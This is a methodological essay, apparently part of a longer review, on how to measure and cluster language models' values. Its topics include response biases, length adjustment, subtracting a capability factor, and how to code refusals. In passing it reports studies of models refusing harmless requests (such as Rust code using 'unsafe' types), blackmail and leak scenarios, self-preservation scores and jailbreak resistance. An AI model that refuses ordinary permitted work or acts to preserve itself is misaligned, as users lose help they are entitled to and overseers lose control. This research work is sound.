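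There is some evidence that post-training pushes models towards desirable answers. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave 244 models a Big Five questionnaire. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that alignment training moves scores towards the desirable end. This would make models look alike on any questionnaire where the good answers are obvious.

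One remedy is to make respondents choose between equally flattering statements. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had two language models rate from 1 to 9 how desirable each statement was for an adult, then formed 30 pairs of statements that covered different traits and differed in desirability by at most 0.18. Nine models answered as 50 invented people with known personalities, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a good impression. Each time, they chose between the paired statements and also gave ordinary ratings of the same 60 statements.

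The instruction to impress shifted the results significantly in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary ratings, but in only four with matched pairs. However, the scores from matched pairs fit the invented personalities less closely, though most correlations stayed above 0.5. Part of that drop may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

Okada and colleagues explicitly asked models to impress, which probably pushes them harder than anything in a normal value survey. Their method would still be useful for dilemmas with several possible answers, such as the Reddit requests on which ten leading models agreed closely, because some options may sound like better advice. Raters could score how good each option sounds beforehand, and the researchers could keep only dilemmas whose options sound equally good.

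Defenders of the shared-values view can reasonably object that matching options for desirability may remove the value along with the habit, because people admire benevolence and a model that values it will often choose the more admired option. The matched test is better suited to measuring whether models also agree when every option is respectable. High agreement in that test would be hard to attribute to a habit of choosing the option that looks good.

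### Yes, no and the order of the options

Forced choices also introduce response habits. Models often give the same answer when asked whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it, although a model that approves should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examined this in 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, at several levels of reasoning. Each of the 20 dilemmas contrasted an action that breaks a moral rule for the greater good with one that keeps the rule.

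A "yes" answer combines a particular word, a position in the list of options, and the act of affirming what the question proposes. Huang separated the word from the position by printing "yes" first in some prompts and "no" first in others. For each order, the bias towards "yes" is scored from −1 to 1. The average of the two scores measures the bias towards the word, and half their difference measures the bias towards the first position.

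Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, had the largest bias, at −0.91 when "yes" came first. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for whichever option came last accounted for −0.21. When "no" comes first, the two preferences oppose each other, and the calculated bias is about −0.49.

To isolate the act of affirming, Huang replaced the answer words with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" and varied which label meant which answer. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, had shown almost no bias on the ordinary questions (−0.08). With neutral labels, it leaned towards affirming whatever the question proposed (+0.42), and it still did so with other sets of labels. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out this tendency on the ordinary questions.

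Asking a model both whether it approves of something and whether it opposes it would largely cancel any tendency to say yes, since a yes to one question counts as a no to the other. Reversing the order of the answer options would not remove that tendency. The problem does not arise when a model chooses between two outcomes, as in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, because neither choice is a yes.

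These habits matter most when a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action under two opposite ways of asking as

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Here θ is the model's stance, from −1 to 1, m is how far the form of the question shifts it, and s is how gradually the answer changes with the stance. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. A model with a stance of 0 picks the action 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. With a stance of 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. Contested questions, which are a fairer test of agreement than easy ones, may therefore also be the questions on which response habits distort the answers most.

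Extended reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not remove them all, and newer models were not consistently less biased. Huang found that it worked better to let models state their decision in their own words and have another model record which action they chose. Two judge models both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers, and they never recorded opposite decisions. The results had a median correlation of 0.87 with stances Huang had estimated separately by asking for ratings on several scales and in several wordings.

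This is good evidence that fairly stable moral judgments underlie the response habits, at least on these familiar dilemmas. The models mostly ranked the dilemmas in a similar order. Gemini 3 Flash ranked them noticeably differently, and its ranking stayed the same across the different forms of rating. Response habits can exaggerate or hide differences between models, but they do not explain this one.

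### Longer answers

Free-text answers avoid the bias toward "yes" or "no", but their length can affect the results. Suppose one model writes 400 words about a dilemma and names eight values, while another writes 100 words and names two. The first model appears to care about four times as many things, but both name two values per 100 words. Clustering the models by count would separate them, while clustering by rate might not. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends that researchers report length and adjust for it.

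Dividing by length can also overcorrect. Writers tend to name the most relevant values early and seldom repeat them, so the fourth hundred words usually adds fewer new values than the first. If the long answer named five values, its rate would fall to 1.25 per hundred words, even if the second model would have named the same five in an equally long answer.

Regression is more flexible. The analyst estimates how much the score typically rises with length, then adjusts every answer to a common length:

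adjusted score = score − β(L − L₀)

where L is the length of the answer, L₀ is the reference length and β is the increase in score per word. If β is 0.02 and L₀ is 250 words, the long answer loses 3 points and the short one gains 3, so both score 5. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used a method of this kind. It estimated the slope from a random third of the open-ended questions and took the median answer length as the reference.

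Adjusting for length with a slope estimated across models would remove some capability along with the verbosity. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers were also more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.7. Average lengths ranged from about 350 to 2,320 words. The extra length seemed to accompany ability without causing it, since GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score with answers of about 990 words. Estimating the slope from longer and shorter answers by the same model to the same question would avoid most of this problem.

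Asking every model for the same length does not fully control for verbosity. In *RECOM* (2026), five models were all told to stay under 50 words, but their average answers ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words. Parikh limited answers to a single word in the one-word census, after a pilot with free-form answers in which Baidu's Ernie 4.5 looked like the clearest outlier in content. That difference came from verbosity and formatting. Under the one-word limit, Ernie 4.5 was in the more conventional half of the models, at 1.38 bits.

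Which models looked unusual also depended a good deal on the strict one-word limit. When Parikh removed the limit and took the first answer in each reply, the most popular answers mostly stayed the same, but the models' unusualness scores had a rank correlation of only 0.58 with their one-word scores.

### Style and values

Even after adjusting for length, researchers have to decide which features of an answer count as values. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) studied 144 traits, from "structured" and "sycophantic" to "poetic". They repeatedly offered each of nine models two traits and told it to adopt one without naming its choice. Another language model then judged which trait the reply expressed. The team used thousands of these comparisons per model to calculate Elo ratings for the traits, the kind of rating used to rank chess players.

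The nine rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.763. All the models put sycophantic and foolish near the bottom, and most put structured first or second. They disagreed more about middle-ranked traits such as poetic, contemplative and playful. The standard deviation of a trait's rank was about 9 places at the top, 16 at the bottom and 23 in the middle.

Some of that pattern is unavoidable, because a trait can have an average rank near 1 only if almost every model ranks it near 1, while an average near 75 can come from agreement or from wide disagreement. But the rankings of "poetic" clearly did differ between models, with a standard deviation of about 37 places. Krishna and colleagues attribute 64.2% of the variation between models to differences in style.

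Their results also suggest that style can change quickly within one company. Between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which probably share a base model, "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.831, lower than the 0.906 between GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. A tree built from these rankings would put GPT-5.1 closer to Claude Haiku 4.5 than to GPT-4o.

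Most people would not call a clustering a grouping by values if it depends mainly on how poetic or playful the models are. Sycophancy is different, because a sycophantic model may tell users that a bad plan is good. A practical test is whether a trait changes what the model recommends or does. If a teacher writes that 5 × 9 is 54, a playful reply and a solemn one can both correct it to 45, but a sycophantic reply may accept the error.

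Huang's transcription method applies this test directly, since it keeps the decision and discards the wording. But the wording might matter. Anthropic's models stood out in Parikh's pressure scenes for naming the user's feelings, which a record of decisions alone would not show. That record leaves out a value if caring about people includes how one speaks to them, but only a habit if values are judged solely by choices.

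## What remains after a general factor is removed

Capability and response habits can each act as a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the difference between models across many measures. To test how much of a grouping such a factor explains, a researcher can subtract it from the value profiles and cluster what is left. If one developer's models still group together, the factor does not fully explain the grouping.

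The approach comes from research on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety mostly measure general ability. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then correlated that score with results on safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench, a test of how well answers match human preferences, the correlation was 0.79, higher than the average correlation between two ability benchmarks (0.68). Such a correlation measures how much a benchmark overlaps with capability, so an analyst has to subtract that overlap to see what remains.

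### Three ways to subtract a general factor

Residualizing uses a capability index from outside the value data. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that it can compare models even after individual benchmarks have become too easy. For each value question, the analyst fits a line across the models:

v_iq = a_q + b_q g_i + r_iq

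Here v_iq is the score of model i on question q, g_i is the model's capability, and a_q and b_q are the intercept and slope for that question. Because each question has its own slope, capability can raise scores on one question and lower them on another. The residual r_iq is the part of the score that capability does not predict. The analyst replaces every score with its residual and clusters the models again.

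Removing the first principal component needs no outside index. The analyst subtracts each question's mean to get x_iq, then finds the weights w_q, with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted sums

t_i = Σ w_q x_iq

vary as much as possible between models. The residual is r_iq = x_iq − t_i w_q. This method removes the largest dimension of difference in the value data, whatever its cause.

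Centring subtracts each model's mean and each question's mean, then adds back the overall mean so as not to subtract it twice:

r_iq = v_iq − (mean of model i) − (mean of question q) + (overall mean)

Surveys of human values commonly subtract each respondent's mean rating. Some people give high ratings to everything, and Shalom Schwartz, quoted by Borg and Bardi, argued that it is "critical to correct for individual differences in use of the response scale". He reasoned that behaviour depends on how much a value matters relative to a person's other values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses profiles adjusted in this way for 959 Americans. Subtracting each question's mean as well removes whatever all the respondents have in common.

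Lee warns that the correction may remove true differences even between people, since someone who cares deeply about everything can end up with the same profile as someone who cares mildly about everything. The scoring manual for Schwartz's revised questionnaire, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), recommends centring for some analyses but not others.

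### Four models from two developers

A small example shows what subtraction can do. Developers A and B each make a small model and a large one. Capability g is −1 for the small models and +1 for the large ones, and the developer variable d is +1 for A's models and −1 for B's. Each model answers two questions, scoring 3g + d on the first and 3g − d on the second.

| Model | Raw scores | Residuals |
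|---|---|---|
| A, small | −2, −4 | 1, −1 |
| A, large | 4, 2 | 1, −1 |
| B, small | −4, −2 | −1, 1 |
| B, large | 2, 4 | −1, 1 |

In the raw scores, the two small models are 2.8 apart in Euclidean distance, as are the two large ones, while each developer's two models are 8.5 apart. The raw tree therefore groups the models by size. Regressing each question on g gives a slope of 3 for both, and subtracting 3g leaves d and −d. Each developer's two models now have identical residuals, while models from different developers are 2.8 apart, so the new tree groups them by developer. The other two methods give the same residuals here because each model's mean is 3g and the first component, which accounts for 90% of the variance, is also proportional to g.

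Both trees are correct, but the raw tree shows which models answer alike, while the residual tree shows which would answer alike if they were equally capable. If capability is a mediator, meaning that it changes what the large models prefer, the residual tree hides values that those models share. Publishing only the residual tree would mean assuming that capability is a confound without showing it.

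Now suppose A makes only large models and B only small ones. A's models all score 4 and 2, and B's all score −4 and −2. The regression fits perfectly, with slopes of 4 and 2, and every residual is zero. Removing capability has also removed the difference between the developers, although they are as different as before. Removing the first component has the same result, because all the models lie on a single line.

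Centring leaves residuals of 1 and −1 for A and −1 and 1 for B, but it avoids the problem only if capability raises both scores equally. If capability alone changed the scores by 4 and 2 and the developers had no influence, the raw scores would be the same, and the residuals would still differ between developers. No calculation on these scores can distinguish the two cases, so the analyst would need a small model from A or a large one from B.

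In real samples, developer and capability are usually partly correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, regressing on capability leaves only 36% of the variance that separates the developers (1 − 0.8²). It is better to estimate the slopes for capability by comparing models from the same developer, then use those slopes to subtract its effect. This preserves the whole difference between developers if capability affects every developer's models in the same way. The method requires at least some developers to have models that differ in capability.

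The residuals can also contain too much capability or noise. If the index has a reliability of 0.8, measurement error reduces the estimated slope from 3 to about 2.4, so subtraction leaves about 0.6g in every score. If 90% of the variance in a set of profiles comes from the general factor, 5% from other stable differences and 5% from random error, the profiles have a reliability of 0.95 before subtraction but only about 0.5 afterwards. A residual tree may therefore look disordered because half of the remaining variance is noise.

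### When the general factor is not capability

The three methods agree in the four-model example because capability raises every score equally and has the largest effect. If either condition fails, they can give opposite answers. If the scores were 3g + d and −3g + d, each model's mean would be d, so centring would remove the developer effect and keep the capability effect. Kirgis reported a trend of this kind, in which more capable models give more weight to care and fairness and less to loyalty and authority. If the scores were g + 3d and g − 3d, the first component would capture the developer effect, and removing it would leave a tree sorted by size.

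An analyst therefore needs separate evidence of what the first component is. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, looked for such evidence in a study of alignment, meaning honest, safe and controllable behaviour. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as protecting privacy, resisting manipulation and accepting correction. In one scenario, a user cites experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5. In a check on 50 scenarios, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters.

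Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. In random data of the same shape, the first component would rarely exceed about 14%, so the small number of models does not explain the result. Scores on all the behaviours rose with the first component except self-preservation, which fell slightly.

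Petrova and Burden then compared the component with the Epoch Capabilities Index for the 19 models with scores on both. The correlation was 0.72, so capability predicts about 52% of the variation in the component (0.72²). This estimate is imprecise, because even if the 19 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.40 to 0.88, or 16% to 78% of the variation.

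Removing this component as "capability" would also remove the part that capability does not predict, which may be what most people would call good behaviour. It would also remove much of the difference between developers. Anthropic's three models ranked first, second and fourth on overall alignment, and Mistral's three ranked last. Capability probably does not explain the order within Mistral, where the Large model scored 2.92 and the Small one 3.05. Petrova and Burden interpret the component as general alignment, but accept that it may only reflect developers training for all these behaviours in similar ways. They also want a larger sample, since they had fewer models than behaviours.

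Some responses to their scenarios are better than others, so a general factor is less surprising than it would be for questions about, say, liberty and tradition. On questionnaires, the component that accounted for 47.1% of the variance seemed to reflect self-description more than ability.

Even for ability benchmarks, the meaning of the first component is disputed. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is often a proxy for model size. To test this on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, he fitted a curve predicting each score from the number of parameters and kept the residuals. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of variance fell from about 62% to 49%. Size therefore explains some of the general factor, but most of it remains after the adjustment. A value study that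 adjusted only for the number of parameters would probably leave much of the effect of capability in its profiles.

A single index can also miss abilities that differ by developer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller second component in benchmark scores, of borderline significance. Models that score high on it are relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and perhaps mathematics. If Claude models still grouped together after an analyst removed general capability from their value profiles, this mix of skills could be part of the reason.

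### How the choice of models changes the result

The slope that an analyst subtracts depends on which models are in the sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) re-ran four tests of agent safety. In one test, models read records of what AI agents had done and judged whether the behaviour was unsafe. For the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model judged correctly had a rank correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16.

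Wang and colleagues ran two more tests on up to 41 models from 12 developers. The first measured whether a model avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and the second measured whether it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 on the first test and +0.26 on the second. After adjusting for capability, the team still found differences between developers, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that equally knowledgeable models can behave differently depending on who made them. But the study included only a few models from each developer, and its capability measure combined two knowledge tests, which may miss skill at acting as an agent.

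The correlation between capability and a value score also depends on how much the models vary in capability, as Epoch AI notes about correlations between benchmarks. Suppose the correlation is 0.72 across a wide range of models. Among leading models with half that spread in capability, it would fall to about 0.46, even if the underlying relationship were the same. A study of leading models alone may therefore find little capability-related variation to remove, and its results would not apply to a sample that included small models.

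### Why centred profiles cannot show convergence

All three methods make the residuals on each question add up to zero across models. This limits how similar the residual profiles can be on average. If the n profiles add up to zero, the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length equals the sum of the n squared lengths plus the products of all ordered pairs of profiles. If every profile has length 1,

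n + n(n − 1) × (average cosine) = 0

so the average cosine similarity is −1/(n − 1). In the four-model example, the two pairs from the same developer have a cosine of 1 and the other four pairs have a cosine of −1, which gives an average of −1/3. With 20 models the average is about −0.05.

A negative average cosine in centred data is not evidence that the models disagree, because the average is the same whether they nearly agree or differ widely. If the developer effect in the example shrank to a hundredth of its size, the residuals would be 0.01 and −0.01 instead of 1 and −1, and every cosine would stay the same. When the profiles have different lengths, the average can move away from −1/(n − 1), but zero is still the wrong baseline.

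Centring can also distort a comparison between strong and weak models. Suppose half the models are strong and share one profile, while the weak ones have profiles of the same length that are unrelated to it and to one another. The question means then equal about half the shared profile, and centring subtracts that half from every model. This gives all the weak models the same negative component, which raises the cosine between any two of them from about 0 to about 0.2.

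*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) applied this kind of centring to capability ratings from LM Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, in eight categories such as coding, maths and creative writing. At each date, the researchers took every developer's best model and removed its overall strength and each category's average level from its ratings. The average cosine between developers' residuals was −0.048, compared with −0.051 after the researchers shuffled the residuals among developers within each category.

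Comparing these two figures could not have revealed a capability profile common to all developers, because centring had already removed any such profile. The study nevertheless treats the closeness of the figures as a sign that none exists. The average is also a poor guide to whether models form groups, since the four-model example has two perfect groups and still a negative average. The individual similarities are more informative and did show groups. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and maths, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions and handling long queries.

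The lengths of the residual profiles are a better guide to convergence, because they shrink as models approach a common profile. In the LM Arena data, they grew at first and then shrank as developers became less specialised. In data on values, shorter residuals could also mean that the models answer more consistently, so an analyst would have to correct for noise first. An analyst could also subtract question means from a human survey instead of the models' own means. The average similarity could then take any value, and a profile that the models share but people do not would remain visible.

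### Scoring a tree against labels

To claim that a tree groups models by developer, an analyst should measure how well it matches the developer labels and compare that with how well it matches capability. The usual method is to cut the tree into groups, sort the models into capability bands, such as the top, middle and bottom thirds of an index, and calculate the adjusted Rand index for each set of labels. The index counts pairs of models:

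index = (matching pairs − expected) / (maximum − expected)

A matching pair shares both a group and a label. The expected number is how many matching pairs would occur by chance, given the sizes of the groups and labels. The maximum is the average of the number of pairs that share a group and the number that share a label. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is the score expected from a random grouping. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) uses this random baseline to check whether repeated clusterings of a model's vocabulary agree.

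The four models form six pairs. Two pairs share a group and two share a developer, so the expected number of matches is 2 × 2/6, or 0.67, and the maximum is 2. The raw tree groups no two models from the same developer, so it scores (0 − 0.67)/(2 − 0.67) = −0.5 against the developer labels and 1 against size. The residual tree scores 1 against the developer labels and −0.5 against size.

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a score as high. The analyst shuffles the labels many times, recalculates the index each time, and computes

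p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

*DV-Lens* (2026) used 128 shuffles that kept the group sizes fixed, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/129, or about 0.008. The minimum is higher for very small samples. Four models can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so even the perfect match in the example would occur by chance one time in three. Twelve models, four from each of three developers, can be divided into three groups of four in 5,775 ways.

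Developer and capability often overlap, so each shuffle should hold one of them fixed. To test for an effect of capability, the analyst shuffles the capability bands among the models within each family. If the tree matches the real bands better than the shuffled ones, capability matters beyond family membership. To test for an effect of the developer, the analyst swaps developer labels only between models in the same capability band. If one company has all the strong models and another has all the weak ones, neither shuffle changes anything, and the tests correctly give no evidence either way.

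Closely related models can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) tested the distances between models without cutting a clustering tree into groups, and found a strong effect of family (p = 0.0002). But its 80 runs included compressed copies of the same models, which were 0.20 apart on average, compared with 0.51 for different models. A test that shuffles such copies separately counts one model several times. Wang and colleagues did not report a p-value from shuffled developer labels because the labels were not interchangeable between models.

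The analyst also has to decide whether a family means models from the same developer or models built on the same base model. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B and a Hermes model built on the same base weights had preferences that correlated at only 0.05. A tree could therefore match developer labels well and base-model labels poorly, so scoring it against both is worthwhile.

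A grouping can be stable without consisting of distinct groups. *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026) removed the first component from the skill ratings of 9,669 footballers, then used the remaining variation to cluster the players into a defensive and an attacking group. Repeated clusterings agreed almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.97, but the silhouette score was only 0.25, which suggests a continuum. The two groups still differed in average overall rating (64.3 and 69.0), so removing the component had not made them equal in ability.

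Analysts can also skip the tree and work with pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) did this for shared failures, holding fixed both the capability level of each pair and the gap between its two members. For values, the equivalent regression would be

similarity = a + b × (average capability) + c × (capability gap) + e × (same developer)

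with the last variable equal to 1 for models from the same company and 0 otherwise. A positive b would mean that more capable models are more alike, and a positive e would mean that a company's models are more alike than their capability predicts. Because this method uses the original similarities, it does not force their average to be negative. Noise would still inflate b, so the similarities need correcting first. The margins of error should come from resampling whole models, as that study did, because its 38 models formed 703 pairs and each model appeared in 37 of them.

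### Whether anyone has tried this with values

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have regressed capability out of value profiles and then clustered the models again. The LM Arena study did something similar with ratings of ability, and Wang and colleagues adjusted single safety scores instead of whole profiles.

Some work on values comes close to testing whether groupings remain after a general factor is removed. In a study of conflicting values, Zhang and colleagues compared the values that pairs of models expressed in response to the same requests. They found a closer match between models from the same company, despite differences in size and capability, but they showed only selected pairs and did not adjust for capability. Parikh found differences between developers in how their models behaved under pressure, and these remained after he adjusted for release date. However,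 he tested one habit at a time, so it is unclear whether whole profiles would also group by developer.

Takemoto's published results from the Moral Machine dilemmas would be a good place to start, because they cover models of very different sizes. An analyst could keep one configuration per model, estimate the effect of capability within each family, and score the raw and residual trees against both sets of labels. If the raw tree matched the capability bands and the residual tree matched the families, real models would resemble the four in the example. If the residual tree matched neither, the analyst would next check whether the residuals were reliable enough to show a grouping.

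## Whether a refusal counts as a value

Clustering compares models' answers to each question, and a refusal provides no obvious answer to compare. Some researchers count a refusal as an answer because it shows what the model prioritizes. Others treat it as a product rule that hides the model's preferences. This choice can change which models are grouped together.

### Two readings of the same refusals

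*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) states that refusals carry moral judgments that developers programmed into a system or that the system learned. When a request sets two values against each other, declining is one way of choosing between them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, Zhang and colleagues describe a user who wanted a birthday letter in the voice of their dead father. Three Claude models declined, acknowledged the user's grief and said that such a letter might blur important boundaries. Another user wanted only the code for a homework exercise, and three older Claude models offered to teach the method instead. An analyst who deleted these replies as missing data would lose some of the clearest evidence of what the models prioritize.

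Restraint also isn't simply a lack of ability. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations between six AI assistants and scripted users with randomly assigned political identities. Google's Gemma refused to take a position on abortion with any user, but all six assistants, including Gemma, adapted their answers to the user when the topic was pineapple on pizza.

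The product reading has equally good evidence, some of it from the same papers. Claude 4 Opus refused biology requests far more often than requests on other topics. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a constitutional classifier, a separate system that screens conversations for dangerous content. The classifier blocked a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet often disagreed on biology for this reason, so a tree could separate them even if the underlying models had the same preferences. Timoneda points out that developers can also add system prompts and output filters, and disclose only part of what they do. An outside observer usually can't tell which step produced a refusal.

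Some refusals are mistakes. Several larger models declined a user's request for code using "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust, while the smaller "mini" versions correctly treated the request as harmless. It would be odd to attribute the larger models' refusals to a value.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted replies by degree of refusal, from flat rejection through explained rejection to rejection with alternatives. OpenAI's o3 gave flat refusals most often, while Claude models usually explained themselves. An explanation provides some evidence that a refusal reflects values, which "I can't help with that" does not. The team interpret refusals both ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of the requests, and they suggest on this basis that it may be the most moral Claude model, but elsewhere they count some of its refusals as over-conservative. The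 models had disagreed on these requests, so the 10% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

### How coding decides the grouping

Suppose three models, P, Q and S, are asked ten questions. P answers all ten. Q refuses four and gives the same answers as P on the other six. S refuses the same four as Q and differs from Q on three of the other six. The distance between two models is the share of compared questions on which they differ.

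| Coding | P and Q | Q and S | P and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal counts as an answer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Refusals dropped | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Q merges with S if analysts count refusals as answers and with P if they drop them, even though the models' behaviour is the same in both rows.

If the refusals hide real preferences on the four questions, the distance between P and Q could be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the distance between Q and S anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Q would be nearer to S than to P only if all four of its hidden answers differed from P's and matched S's. On the product reading, therefore, dropping the refusals gives the more likely grouping, though not a certain one.

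Both codings have drawbacks. Counting refusal as an answer treats every shared refusal as agreement, even if one model declined on moral grounds and a filter blocked the other. Dropping refusals tends to remove contested questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with respondents to a European survey, and its main analysis left out any question that at least one model refused completely. Two of the omitted questions were about where respondents stood between left and right and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. These were also the two questions that people skipped most often (14.9% and 13.2%). One model's refusals can therefore remove a question for every other model, and the removed questions are likely to be those that would have distinguished the models.

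A third option is to replace refusals with substitute answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals from its main analysis, then checks the results by substituting each item's most common response. If that response is calculated across all models, the substitution makes models that refuse often look more like the majority and like one another. The method is therefore useful for checking a main result but poorly suited to building a tree of models.

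### Flat refusals, soft refusals and disclaimers

All of this assumes that the analyst can identify refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refused political requests more often when the requests concerned China. The difference was 18.4 percentage points when only open refusals counted, and 32.3 points when hedged, partial answers counted too. A procedure can also flag replies that aren't refusals. Huang's procedure flagged 121 replies by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals, but 118 of them engaged with the dilemma and objected only to putting a moral question on a numeric scale.

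*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts replies into three categories. One of them, partial refusal, covers replies that comply but add a disclaimer or an ethical caution. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) uses finer categories. Kanke asked four models to respond to 80 claims using a rhetorical fallacy, such as a personal attack or a change of subject, and had two other models judge the 23,990 replies. A reply counted as a soft refusal if it supplied the fallacy with disclaimers that undercut it, and as labelled if it named the fallacy while producing it. Some replies did both, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

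| Model | Refused | Soft refusal | Labelled | Neither refused nor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 24.6% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 1.7% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 3.6% | 19.3% | 79.9% |

If refusal is coded as yes or no, Claude groups with GPT-5.5, but if the models are grouped by their share of labelled replies, GPT-5.5 groups with Grok. Kanke concludes that no single scale from less to more compliant can describe the four models. The soft-refusal figures are the least reliable, because the two judges' chance-corrected agreement on that category was modest (kappa of 0.45) and no human checked the labels.

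The wording of the request affected refusals much more than the claim did. Average refusal rates for the 80 claims ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. But when the user said they were running a political campaign, Claude refused 85.2% of requests and GPT-5.5 refused all of them. When the user wanted examples for teaching debate students, neither model refused more than 0.6% of requests. Kanke interprets this as a reaction to surface features of the request, which fits the product reading.

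I don't think the result settles it, because purpose matters morally.

A person might also help a teacher but refuse to help a campaign. When the models helped the debate coach, they labelled the fallacy in at least 89% of replies, as a good teaching example should. Claude refused more often when the claim was true (54.3%) than when it was contested (38.7%), and in eight replies it gave the claim's truth as its reason. A filter for sensitive topics probably wouldn't produce that pattern.

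### Models that refuse the same things

Two models can refuse equally often and still refuse different requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests, five times each. Each set of three requests posed the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from a toxin or a tightly controlled organism. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

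The team then correlated the models' refusals request by request and clustered 18 of the models, using 1 minus the rank correlation as the distance. This groups models by the pattern of their refusals and largely ignores the rate. Grok 4.20, which refused 46.3% of the time, was grouped with Claude Opus 4.7, which refused 90.9%, because both refused more as the risk rose. GPT-5.5 refused 65.8% of the time but was placed in the other group, among models that mostly answered everything. Kimi K2.6 is an exception in Grok's group, since it refused nearly as many of the harmless requests (91.5%) as of the riskiest (95.3%).

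DeepSeek R1's refusals correlated negatively with those of all four Anthropic models, at −0.23 to −0.33. Anthropic's models refused design tasks most, while R1's refusals fell mainly on requests to write analysis scripts. However, only about two of R1's roughly 700 replies were refusals by the strict count, so the correlation depends on a handful of requests. Some of the replies counted as refusals may not be refusals, since one of the study's definitions also includes non-responsive answers such as truncated text.

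Weidener and colleagues think Anthropic's high refusal rates reflect the whole service that a customer uses, and not necessarily the model's weights. Of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models, 2,218 carried the same reason code, which cites safety policy. Some of this uniformity may come from the coding, because the team automatically gave that code to replies that a provider's filter had blocked. Stronger evidence comes from changing the system prompt, which moved the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for three other models.

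Anthropic's refusals varied by task, however. Even for harmless human proteins, its models refused 83.6% of requests to design enzymes but 10.1% of requests to predict structures. That looks like a judgment about how directly someone could use the output, but a well-trained classifier could make the same distinction. A tree built from these refusals is therefore sound evidence of which services behave alike, but much weaker evidence of which models share values.

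### Why safety training is not one number

An analyst who suspects that safety training drives the groups might try to subtract its intensity, as one would subtract capability. That takes a single number for intensity, and Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, give good reasons to doubt that one exists. They ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. For each benchmark they fitted

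P(rewarded answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

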